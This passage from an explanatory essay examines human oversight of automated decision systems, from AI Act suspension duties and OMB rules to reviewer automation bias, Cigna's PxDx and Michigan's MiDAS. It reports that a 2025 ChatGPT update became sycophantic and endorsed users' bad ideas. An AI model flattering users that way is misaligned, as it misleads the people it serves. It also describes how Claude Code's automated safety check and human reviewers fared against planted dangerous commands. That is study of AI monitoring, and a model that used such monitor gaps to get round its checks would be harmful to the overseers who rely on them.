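Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system that may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's text also requires them to inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A deployer needs only "reason to consider" that there is such a risk. This threshold is rightly low, since Knight's example shows the danger of waiting for a diagnosis. The duty falls on the organisation, so Corven could probably not defend itself by explaining that its committee was not due to meet. But Article 26 does not set a deadline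 in hours, specify who must order the suspension or lay down conditions for restarting.

This may not apply to Corven for some time. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, a system already in use when those rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but an insurer with an old pricing system has no final deadline.

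*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) is a memorandum, known as M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It requires US federal agencies to safely discontinue any use of "high-impact" AI that does not comply with a set of minimum practices. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, monitoring, human oversight and an impact assessment signed by the official who accepts the risk. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document them for each high-impact use. Agencies must also have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly, and must provide a fail-safe where practicable.

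The AI Act's duty to suspend begins when someone suspects harm. The American duty, in M-25-21, applies when a safeguard is missing, even if nothing has gone wrong, and so puts into practice the argument that accountability comes before deployment. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this idea through memoranda from the Biden and Trump administrations to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

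Small pilots are exempt from the rule if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a US system like Robodebt could have continued without breaching it.

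An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact. When the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a use may sometimes be correct, but a rule that requires agencies to comply or stop gives them a strong reason to decide that it does not apply to them.

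Later policies have made that easier. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category needing closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In October the Department of Homeland Security let its chief AI officer intervene to keep systems running by waiving any requirement in the department's AI directive. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) adds that the officer can waive the directive's prohibitions too, and that experts were alarmed.

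### Who can refuse a release

Approval before release matters more for companies that develop the most capable AI models than for most organisations. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. A company that offers access only through its own servers can still withdraw a model, but millions of people may have used it by then.

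Developers' safety frameworks set out who decides, though companies revise them often. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's safety and security committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decide together. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave the decision to corporate governance bodies, such as its internal safety councils.

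Under the first two arrangements, safety staff can advise against a release, but a person who also answers for the company's revenue has a decisive say. The bank described earlier was stricter and could not use its credit model until the validation team agreed in writing. The nearest equivalent is the OpenAI board committee. When Delaware's attorney general approved the company's restructuring in October 2025, one condition was that this committee could halt a release. Directors do not attend every launch meeting, so the power is useful only if somebody tells them about a problem in time.

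In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which became so flattering that it endorsed users' bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days, which it could do quickly because the model ran on its own servers. It later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because measurements and trials with users looked good. It also said it would treat such behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch in future. The testers had some of the understanding that Gaube and colleagues consider necessary, but no control over the release.

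### Who gets a system withdrawn

Johnson and colleagues looked for cases in which critics had called on an organisation to abandon an algorithm, or the organisation had already abandoned one because of actual or potential harm. They chose 40 cases, 24 of which had ended in abandonment by the time they wrote. They built a timeline for each case from news articles, court papers and other public documents.

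Most of the abandoned systems were ended by the organisations that developed or used them, not by court order or legislation. The pressure to end them typically came from outside. Someone discovered that the system existed or was doing harm, gathered evidence and publicised it, and the organisation had to respond. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years and could have stopped at any time. The trigger was an Associated Press article, which also prompted a US senator to ask questions. The department decided to halt the pilot two weeks after the article appeared.

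Outsiders are slow to find out about AI systems. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public knew about it. Critics who do learn of a system often cannot test it, because only officials can run it. In every past case that ended through enforcement by a court or government agency, the decision took much longer, often years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

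These cases cannot show how often organisations withdraw systems on their own initiative, because Johnson and colleagues found them by searching for public campaigns and using databases of reported incidents. A company that quietly switched off a bad model after an internal test would rarely appear in those sources. The researchers also suspect that owners had undisclosed reasons, such as pressure from shareholders. The study supports the narrower conclusion that, in the publicised cases, an internal trigger either did not exist or did not work before outsiders noticed the harm.

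Abandoning an algorithm after deployment did not usually help the people it had already harmed, because in most cases the organisation did not reconsider past decisions. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not look again at CVs their software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen closed investigations. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut, while hundreds of others in the same position received nothing.

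In 2020, an algorithm adjusted pupils' A-level grades. After students protested, British exam boards withdrew all the algorithm's grades and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments. They could do this within days because schools had already submitted an assessment for every pupil.

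## When a human reviewer changes the outcome

People intervene in AI systems most often by accepting or rejecting a single output. They rarely stop or withdraw a whole system. At Aldmere, for example, a clerk has to confirm each suspension before the letter goes out. If the clerk confirms every suspension, claimants are no better off than if the system had sent the letters itself, yet organisations often cite such reviewers as evidence that people are in control.

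### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer changes an outcome when she notices that an output is wrong and acts on it. To notice an error, Aldmere's clerk needs information from outside the system, such as the claimant's payslips. She also needs enough time to read them and the competence to interpret them under the benefit rules. To act on the error, she needs the authority to reject the suspension and protection from reprisal, so that she does not lose a promotion or her job for rejecting it.

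If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. A clerk with ten seconds per case will not open the payslips, and more time will not help if the clerk has only the system's conclusion to read. In the AI Act's duties for deployers, only the vague word "support" covers time and protection from reprisal. A separate EU law protects people who review automated decisions on digital labour platforms from reprisal.

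### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who has everything she needs may trust the system too much. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes automation bias as a tendency to defer to automated systems and so scrutinise decisions less. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, like a nurse who does not check a feverish patient because the sepsis alarm has not gone off. It also leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Experts make both kinds of error. Green cites a study of police in London, who judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

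Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore a tool after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. A reviewer therefore has to disagree with the tool in the right cases, not just often.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. They doubt that providers are the right party to hold this duty, because the causes of automation bias include the organisation around the reviewer as well as the design of the software. Only the reviewer's employer can reduce her caseload, for example. Awareness may not help much either. Green reports that automation bias persisted in experiments even after training and explicit instructions to verify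 the system's output.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some preserve staff's discretion to depart from an algorithm, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Restrictions on fully automated decisions are the easiest to evade, since an agency can comply by adding someone to click "approve". None of the documents that call for meaningful oversight defines it precisely.

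Green's second criticism is that oversight rules can make a flawed system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, but it let judges use the tool in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. Green thinks the court relied on judges to correct faults that research suggests they cannot reliably correct. Such rules also tend to shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

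Green applies the same reasoning to overrides. Officials who expect staff to overrule an algorithm frequently must think it is often wrong or leaves out something important, so they should improve it or stop using it. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification, and the agency should not use the algorithm until it has democratic approval. This would move much of the accountability to the period before deployment.

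Green's argument is strongest where nobody has checked whether reviewers catch errors. His broader claim, that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms, is harder to defend, because he acknowledged one study in which staff overrode many errors, and several more favourable results have appeared since. Reviewers seem to do well in some settings and very badly in others, depending largely on whether the five needs are met.

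### Information that does not come from the system

The study that Green acknowledged comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool scored the risk to the children in each report from 1 to 20. It labelled some of the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which workers could skip only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong values, making some of the displayed scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

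Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that the tool had underestimated and around 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the others.

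The workers clearly did not just follow the score, but their correction was far from complete. More than half of the families with a mistaken label still got an investigation, though some may have needed one for other reasons, since most of the scoring errors were small.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Workers could hear or read the original allegation and look up the family's records themselves, including the values the tool had got wrong. They had time to do this, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The study is retrospective, so it cannot show which of these mattered most. It also does not show how well someone who had always worked with the tool would do.

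An explanation from the system is a poor substitute for the records. In the studies Green reviews, explanations did not improve people's use of algorithmic predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. Allegheny's tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing its inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from looking at the original data.

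Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, later studied the same kind of decision with a stronger design, a randomised trial (N=4,681) with child protection workers in another American county. Teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could also consult a risk score, which they were free to ignore. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, even though the teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it.

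The trial shows that the tool helped the workers. It is weaker evidence that the workers improved on the tool, because the trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills could only estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, and they concluded that workers with the tool probably did better. This seems plausible, since the workers had information the algorithm lacked and could consider whether a visit would help.

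In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some had a system designed to be fair, and others had one that discriminated. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not remove nationality bias.

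These professionals may have lacked a different kind of information. Discrimination, like the wrong suspensions of seasonal workers, is a pattern across many decisions, and any single recommendation to reject a woman can look reasonable. The EU Policy Lab recommends regularly showing reviewers figures on how their decisions affect different groups. Such figures might not have been enough here, because participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

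### Time and repetition

The best-known example of hurried review comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was one for which the company considered the test or treatment necessary. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor for rejection. Former employees said that the doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening patients' files. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

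Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at that pace. Each month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many cases they had handled.

PxDx shows how a signature can hide who made a decision, although it involves no machine learning. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Staff estimated that the company would then refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save roughly $2.4 million. Whoever approved that change had far more influence over the outcome of those claims than the doctors who later signed the letters. In an accountable structure, the list would have an owner who had to justify it.

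Cigna disputes this account and told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". Cigna (2023) later described PxDx as simple software that matches codes. It said the software was neither AI nor an algorithm and had helped pay doctors faster. It also said the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment.

No court has yet decided whether the process was lawful. Patients sued in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) narrowed the case but let part of it continue. The judge found that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The health plans require a medical director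 to determine whether care is necessary. One of Cigna's main arguments was that it met this requirement because its doctors used the algorithm, but Courthouse News reports that the judge was not persuaded.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken the federal law on employee benefits. By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027 and mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut over PxDx.

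Reviewers at Cigna also had little time for more complicated work. Internal dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive procedure in advance, according to a later report by the same two newsrooms, reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. A former reviewing doctor recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do these cases well in that time.

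Repetition can wear down reviewers' attention even when they have no time limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before running many commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

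The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught six of them. Adding human review to the automated check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and was announcing that the automated check would become the default. The automated check also did better in Anthropic's figures from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings,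 so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In normal use, people reject only 3% of individual permission requests in Claude Code, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Attention may not explain the whole difference, because a programmer can dislike a plan that is safe. Still, plans come up less often, and they let the programmer decide something she cares about, which is how the work will be done. A request to run one command interrupts her and is usually harmless. Organisations may get more from reviewers by asking them for fewer, larger decisions.

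At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, an AI system offers recruiters 100 candidates for each vacancy from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can choose from this list, search the database themselves, or do both, and they contact about 23 people per vacancy on average. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. It divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. At a ratio of 0.7, recruiters who contacted 10% of the men in the database would contact 7% of the women.

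If recruiters had simply contacted the AI system's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who ignored the list and did their own search reached 0.813. Those who looked at the list before searching reached 0.854, the fairest result of the three. The ratio was also lowest for candidates whose entries recruiters only saw, higher for those whose CVs they opened, and highest for those they contacted.

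Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the type of job, so some of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may come from the jobs. A fairer comparison uses only vacancies where recruiters looked at the list. For these, the ratio was 0.710 among the system's top candidates and 0.791 among the people recruiters picked from the list. The recruiters improved the shortlist without seeing names, photos or stated gender. The study did not measure whether the candidates got the jobs. Kaya works for Jobindex.

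The Danish result seems to contradict the Joint Research Centre's, but the tasks differed. The Danish recruiters were doing their ordinary work, with real vacancies and a database they could search independently. They also had to choose a group of people instead of responding to a recommendation.

### Authority and the fear of using it

Clerks in Polish job centres were formally allowed to overrule an algorithm, but they rarely did. From 2014, a scoring system used 24 pieces of data, such as age, disability and interview answers, to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% were placed in the third group, for people with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres had little to offer them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that clerks changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases.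 Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a change.

The clerks' agreement probably did not reflect confidence in the system. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the scoring was useless in their daily work, and 80% said it should change. The national audit office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. Most of these people could see the problem, but clerks took personal responsibility if they changed the computer's result and did not have to explain accepting it. After the Constitutional Court ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, the government decided to abolish the system.

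The clerks' behaviour also varied between job centres. In some, the computer's answer was final, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how staff supervised it. An employer can influence most of these. For example, it could require staff to give a written reason for accepting a doubtful result as well as for changing one, so that agreeing is no longer the safer choice.

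Judges have much more independence than clerks, and they depart from algorithms far more often. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date, and concludes that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over the years. The review shows that automation bias is not inevitable, although most of the evidence is American and the search was not exhaustive.

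The judges' freedom did not improve their decisions. In the randomised trial, judges with the tool made about as many errors as judges without it. Green cites research in which American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Authority lets reviewers use what they know, whether or not it is relevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances, which the researchers had found in the case reports. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this is a poor guide to how a defendant will behave.

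### What an override rate can show

A reviewer's override rate is by itself a poor measure of how well they catch errors, though managers often use it because it is easy to count. Suppose that Aldmere's system proposes 1,000 suspensions and 20 of them are wrong. A clerk who rejects exactly those 20 has an override rate of 2%, but so does a clerk who rejects 20 at random and probably catches none of the errors.

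The rate combines three quantities:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs rejected) + (share of outputs that are right × share of right outputs rejected)

A low override rate may mean that the system is very accurate or that reviewers are not paying attention. Poland's rate of under 1% would have been reassuring if almost all the profiles had been correct. A high rate is just as ambiguous, as the research on judges shows. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with the system as a sign that the human involvement is not real. Constant agreement is a reasonable reason to investigate, but the override rate makes a poor target, because clerks with a monthly quota of overrides could meet it by rejecting correct suspensions.

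An organisation can judge its reviewers only if it knows which outputs were wrong. It can have an experienced colleague reassess a random sample without seeing the first decision, wait for outcomes that settle the question, or plant known errors. Researchers could identify wrong outputs in Allegheny County because of an accidental fault, and Anthropic could do so in Claude Code because it had planted commands. Without those commands, the 3% rejection rate in Claude Code could have meant that the other 97% of requests were harmless.

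Changes in the override rate are more useful than its level. If clerks normally reject 2% of suspensions and the figure jumps to 8% after an update, the system's behavior has probably changed. A fall to zero in the week that a manager introduces a productivity bonus probably means that the clerks are reviewing cases differently.

### Reviewing everything or reviewing a share

Whether reviewers have enough time depends partly on how many decisions each must review. Suppose an insurer makes 20,000 automated decisions a day and employs ten reviewers, each of whom can concentrate for six hours. Each reviewer must then handle 2,000 decisions a day, which leaves 10.8 seconds for each decision. If a proper review takes three minutes, the insurer needs 1,000 hours of review a day, or about 167 reviewers.

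An organisation that cannot hire 157 more people can review only some of the decisions properly. At three minutes each, ten reviewers can check 1,200 cases a day, or 6% of the total. Whether this is better than reviewing every case for 10.8 seconds depends on how many errors those 1,200 cases contain. In the following table, 2% of all decisions are wrong, or 400 a day. Reviewers catch 10% of the errors they see when they have 10.8 seconds per case, and 70% when they have three minutes. All these figures are invented.

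| Approach | Reviewers | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, 10.8 seconds each | 10 | 20,000 | 400 | 40 |
| A random 6%, three minutes each | 10 | 1,200 | 24 | 17 |
| A selected 6% containing half the errors | 10 | 1,200 | 200 | 140 |
| Everything, three minutes each | 167 | 20,000 | 400 | 280 |

With these numbers, reviewing a random sample catches fewer errors than hastily reviewing everything. Selection is worthwhile only if it finds cases more likely to be wrong than average. To match the 40 errors caught by reviewing everything, the selected cases would have to include at least 58 errors, about 2.4 times as many as a random 6% would.

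The insurer might select for review decisions that could do serious damage, cases unlike those the system was tested on, and any type of case that has recently attracted complaints. It should be wary of relying on the system's own confidence. After the faulty update, Corven's system could have been completely confident that people with seasonal wages were hiding income, and no reviewer would then have seen their cases.

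Reviewers should therefore keep some time to check a random sample of the unselected decisions. In the example, these 18,800 decisions contain 200 errors, or about 1%. If reviewers check 100 a day, they will see 2,000 in a month of 20 working days and should find about 15 errors. If they find 30, the selection rule is missing something new. The random sample corrects few cases directly, but it gives the owner a reason to stop or change the system.

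An automated check can help select which actions a person reviews. In Claude Code, the check allows most actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the software returns to manual approval. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Whoever sets up such a check is accountable for what it lets through.

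Selective review disadvantages people whose cases nobody selects. It may also be unlawful where the rules require a person to decide every case, as they do for medical refusals in many American states. An organisation can instead hire more reviewers, or delay a harmful decision until somebody has reviewed it properly, as Aldmere does with suspensions. Cigna did something similar before PxDx. It often paid small claims without a full review, because the review could cost more than the claim.

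## How affected people reach someone who can change a decision

People can object to a decision even if no reviewer selects their case. Objecting helps them only if the organisation's contact point puts them in touch with someone who can change the decision. At Corven, claimants' calls to the complaints line did not stop the wrong letters.

### From the letter to a corrected decision

Suppose Aldmere suspends a hotel worker's housing benefit because the system has mistaken her summer wages for undeclared income. She first has to learn about the suspension and the software's part in it. If the letter does not mention the system, she may assume that an official read her file and found something wrong, and so have no reason to suspect a fault that affects other people too. If the letter goes to an old address, she may learn nothing until her rent is overdue.

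She then needs a channel she can use, such as a telephone line open after her shift or an office where somebody speaks her language. Organisations increasingly use a chatbot for this. Stanford Law School's essay on the accountability lag warns that a chatbot can let an institution handle more enquiries while making it harder for each customer to reach someone authorised to solve the problem.

When a claimant calls about a decision, the person who answers must have her file and the power to change the result. A call handler whose screen shows only "suspended: income" can only read that out. The claimant also needs reasons specific enough to dispute. She cannot do much with "undeclared income", but if the office tells her that it could not find her July wages from the Grand Hotel in her declaration, she can send a copy of the page where she declared them.

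Deadlines are usually stricter for claimants than for the office deciding their cases. If a claimant whose payments have stopped has two weeks to object but the office has no time limit, it may reach the right decision only after she has been evicted. A better rule sets a deadline for the office and restarts her payments if the office misses it, so that the office bears the cost of its delay.

Correcting the decision means paying her what she missed, cancelling any penalty and telling anyone else who acted on the mistake, such as a debt collector. Finally, somebody has to report the error and its cause to the system owner. Otherwise the office may restore her benefit in August and the system may suspend it again in September.

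Some people drop out at each of these steps, and the losses compound. If nine in ten people get through each of the first six (notice, channel, person, reasons, deadline and correction), only 53% of those with a valid complaint will get their decision corrected. The last step does little for them, but it protects everyone whose claim the system has not yet processed.

### Accountability sinks

An organisation can employ plenty of helpline staff and still have no working contact point if those staff cannot change a decision and callers cannot reach anyone who can. The economist Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine*, calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink.

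Today in the Markets' *Why accountability is an increasingly elusive endeavour* retells the example of an overbooked flight. The airline removes the passengers with the fewest frequent-flyer miles. They can complain to the employee at the gate, who did not set the policy and cannot change it. Even a passenger who could phone the chief executive would be told that this was company policy.

Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, which holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. The law is too strict for decisions that nobody can undo. The football club's treasurer cannot return a used mower, but she can still answer for buying it. The law does apply well at a contact point, though. The gate employee's apology does not account for the decision, because he had no choice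 in it. The chief executive could change the policy, so she cannot excuse herself by calling it company policy.

An accountability sink also keeps information from the people who need it. In an example from Working Library's *The Unaccountability Machine*, a hotel company's management cuts the number of cleaners, and a guest arrives to find no room ready. The clerk can offer a voucher, but the manager who made the cut never hears about the guest. The voucher may make this worse, because a guest who accepts it stops complaining.

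An organisation can create an accountability sink without meaning to. Aldmere could do so by hiring a call centre to relieve its clerks and, for good privacy reasons, not letting the call handlers edit claims. To avoid this, it would have to let the handlers pass a disputed case to a named clerk who can reinstate the payment.

### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to check claims and detect fraud. The agency needed money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor had found it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

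MiDAS followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of rules. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a federal judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said it was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When a person's benefits did not seem to fit the wages an employer had paid, MiDAS issued a questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had ten days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS found them guilty of fraud by default.

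Replying to the questionnaire could also be risky, because certain answers produced an automatic finding of fraud. One question, quoted in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits. The notice did not explain why the system had flagged the claimant, so an honest claimant had no specific allegation to rebut.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS checked claims from the previous six years and posted its questions to claimants' online accounts, even if they had stopped claiming long before. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the system had no other way to notify them. Teddy Broe, one of these claimants, collected benefits in 2013, and in July 2014 the agency ruled that he had not been eligible. When he wrote in April 2015 to explain that he no longer used the account, he already owed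 more than $8,000 in penalties and interest. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as too late, but decided in his favour in November.

Grant Bauserman did see the notices from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, and he protested on time through its website. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) records that the agency demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014. His protest went to the state's hearings office, which sent it back to the agency. The agency took his tax refund while the protest was still undecided. In September 2015, almost ten months after the notices, it reviewed the information he had sent and declared its findings void.

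Others lost much more than a tax refund. Carr describes people who lost their homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt or could no longer sign a lease. When lawyers started to challenge the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them.

MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015, and an initial state review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that the 93% applied to findings no human had reviewed, and that the state had so far confirmed just over 20,000 false findings. These figures imply that the initial review had covered about 22,000 cases, so the 93% may not hold for all 50,000. Later accounts put the number of people falsely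 accused at about 40,000, which is lower than the number of cases partly because some people, including Bauserman, received more than one notice.

The appeals alone could have alerted the agency. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found only 8% of appeals had confirmed the fraud. If the system's owner had received a monthly count of reversals, they would have known within a few months that something was badly wrong. Instead, officials overturned findings one at a time while MiDAS kept producing new ones.

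Bauserman and Broe sued, and their case reached the state's Supreme Court twice. In 2022 the court ruled that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that a judge had given final approval to a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The state had already refunded many people the money it had wrongly collected. According to the AI Incident Database, the settlement covered only people whose pay or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, so most of the 40,000 received nothing from it.

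### Rights to a human and to an explanation

European law gives people some of what Michigan's claimants lacked. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. When the decision relies on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. The organisation normally has a month to respond.

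Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, which leaves a large gap. If a clerk at Aldmere properly considers each suspension, the article does not entitle the hotel worker to a second opinion. The gap matters because reviewers do not reliably catch errors. Courts and regulators have at least resisted companies that use token reviewers to escape the article. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the judges found that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic. They also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold relevant explanations. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the same year that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

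Enforcement is slow even when no human was involved in the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, software blocked Uber drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings. A French human rights group complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French privacy regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 because of the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, saying that the fine is disproportionate and the practices are in the past. A fine may deter other companies, but it does not repay the drivers' lost earnings.

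The drivers had an organisation that knew the law, but nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know about their right to human intervention, according to a survey cited in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). PPC Land also reports that the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even where a human could have made the decision. This was still a proposal in August 2026.

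The AI Act covers some of the decisions that Article 22 misses. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most high-risk uses, even if a human made the final choice. But it probably has little effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The article sets no deadline for the explanation and gives no right to have the decision reviewed. A deployer that cannot obtain its vendor's records may also be unable to explain much.

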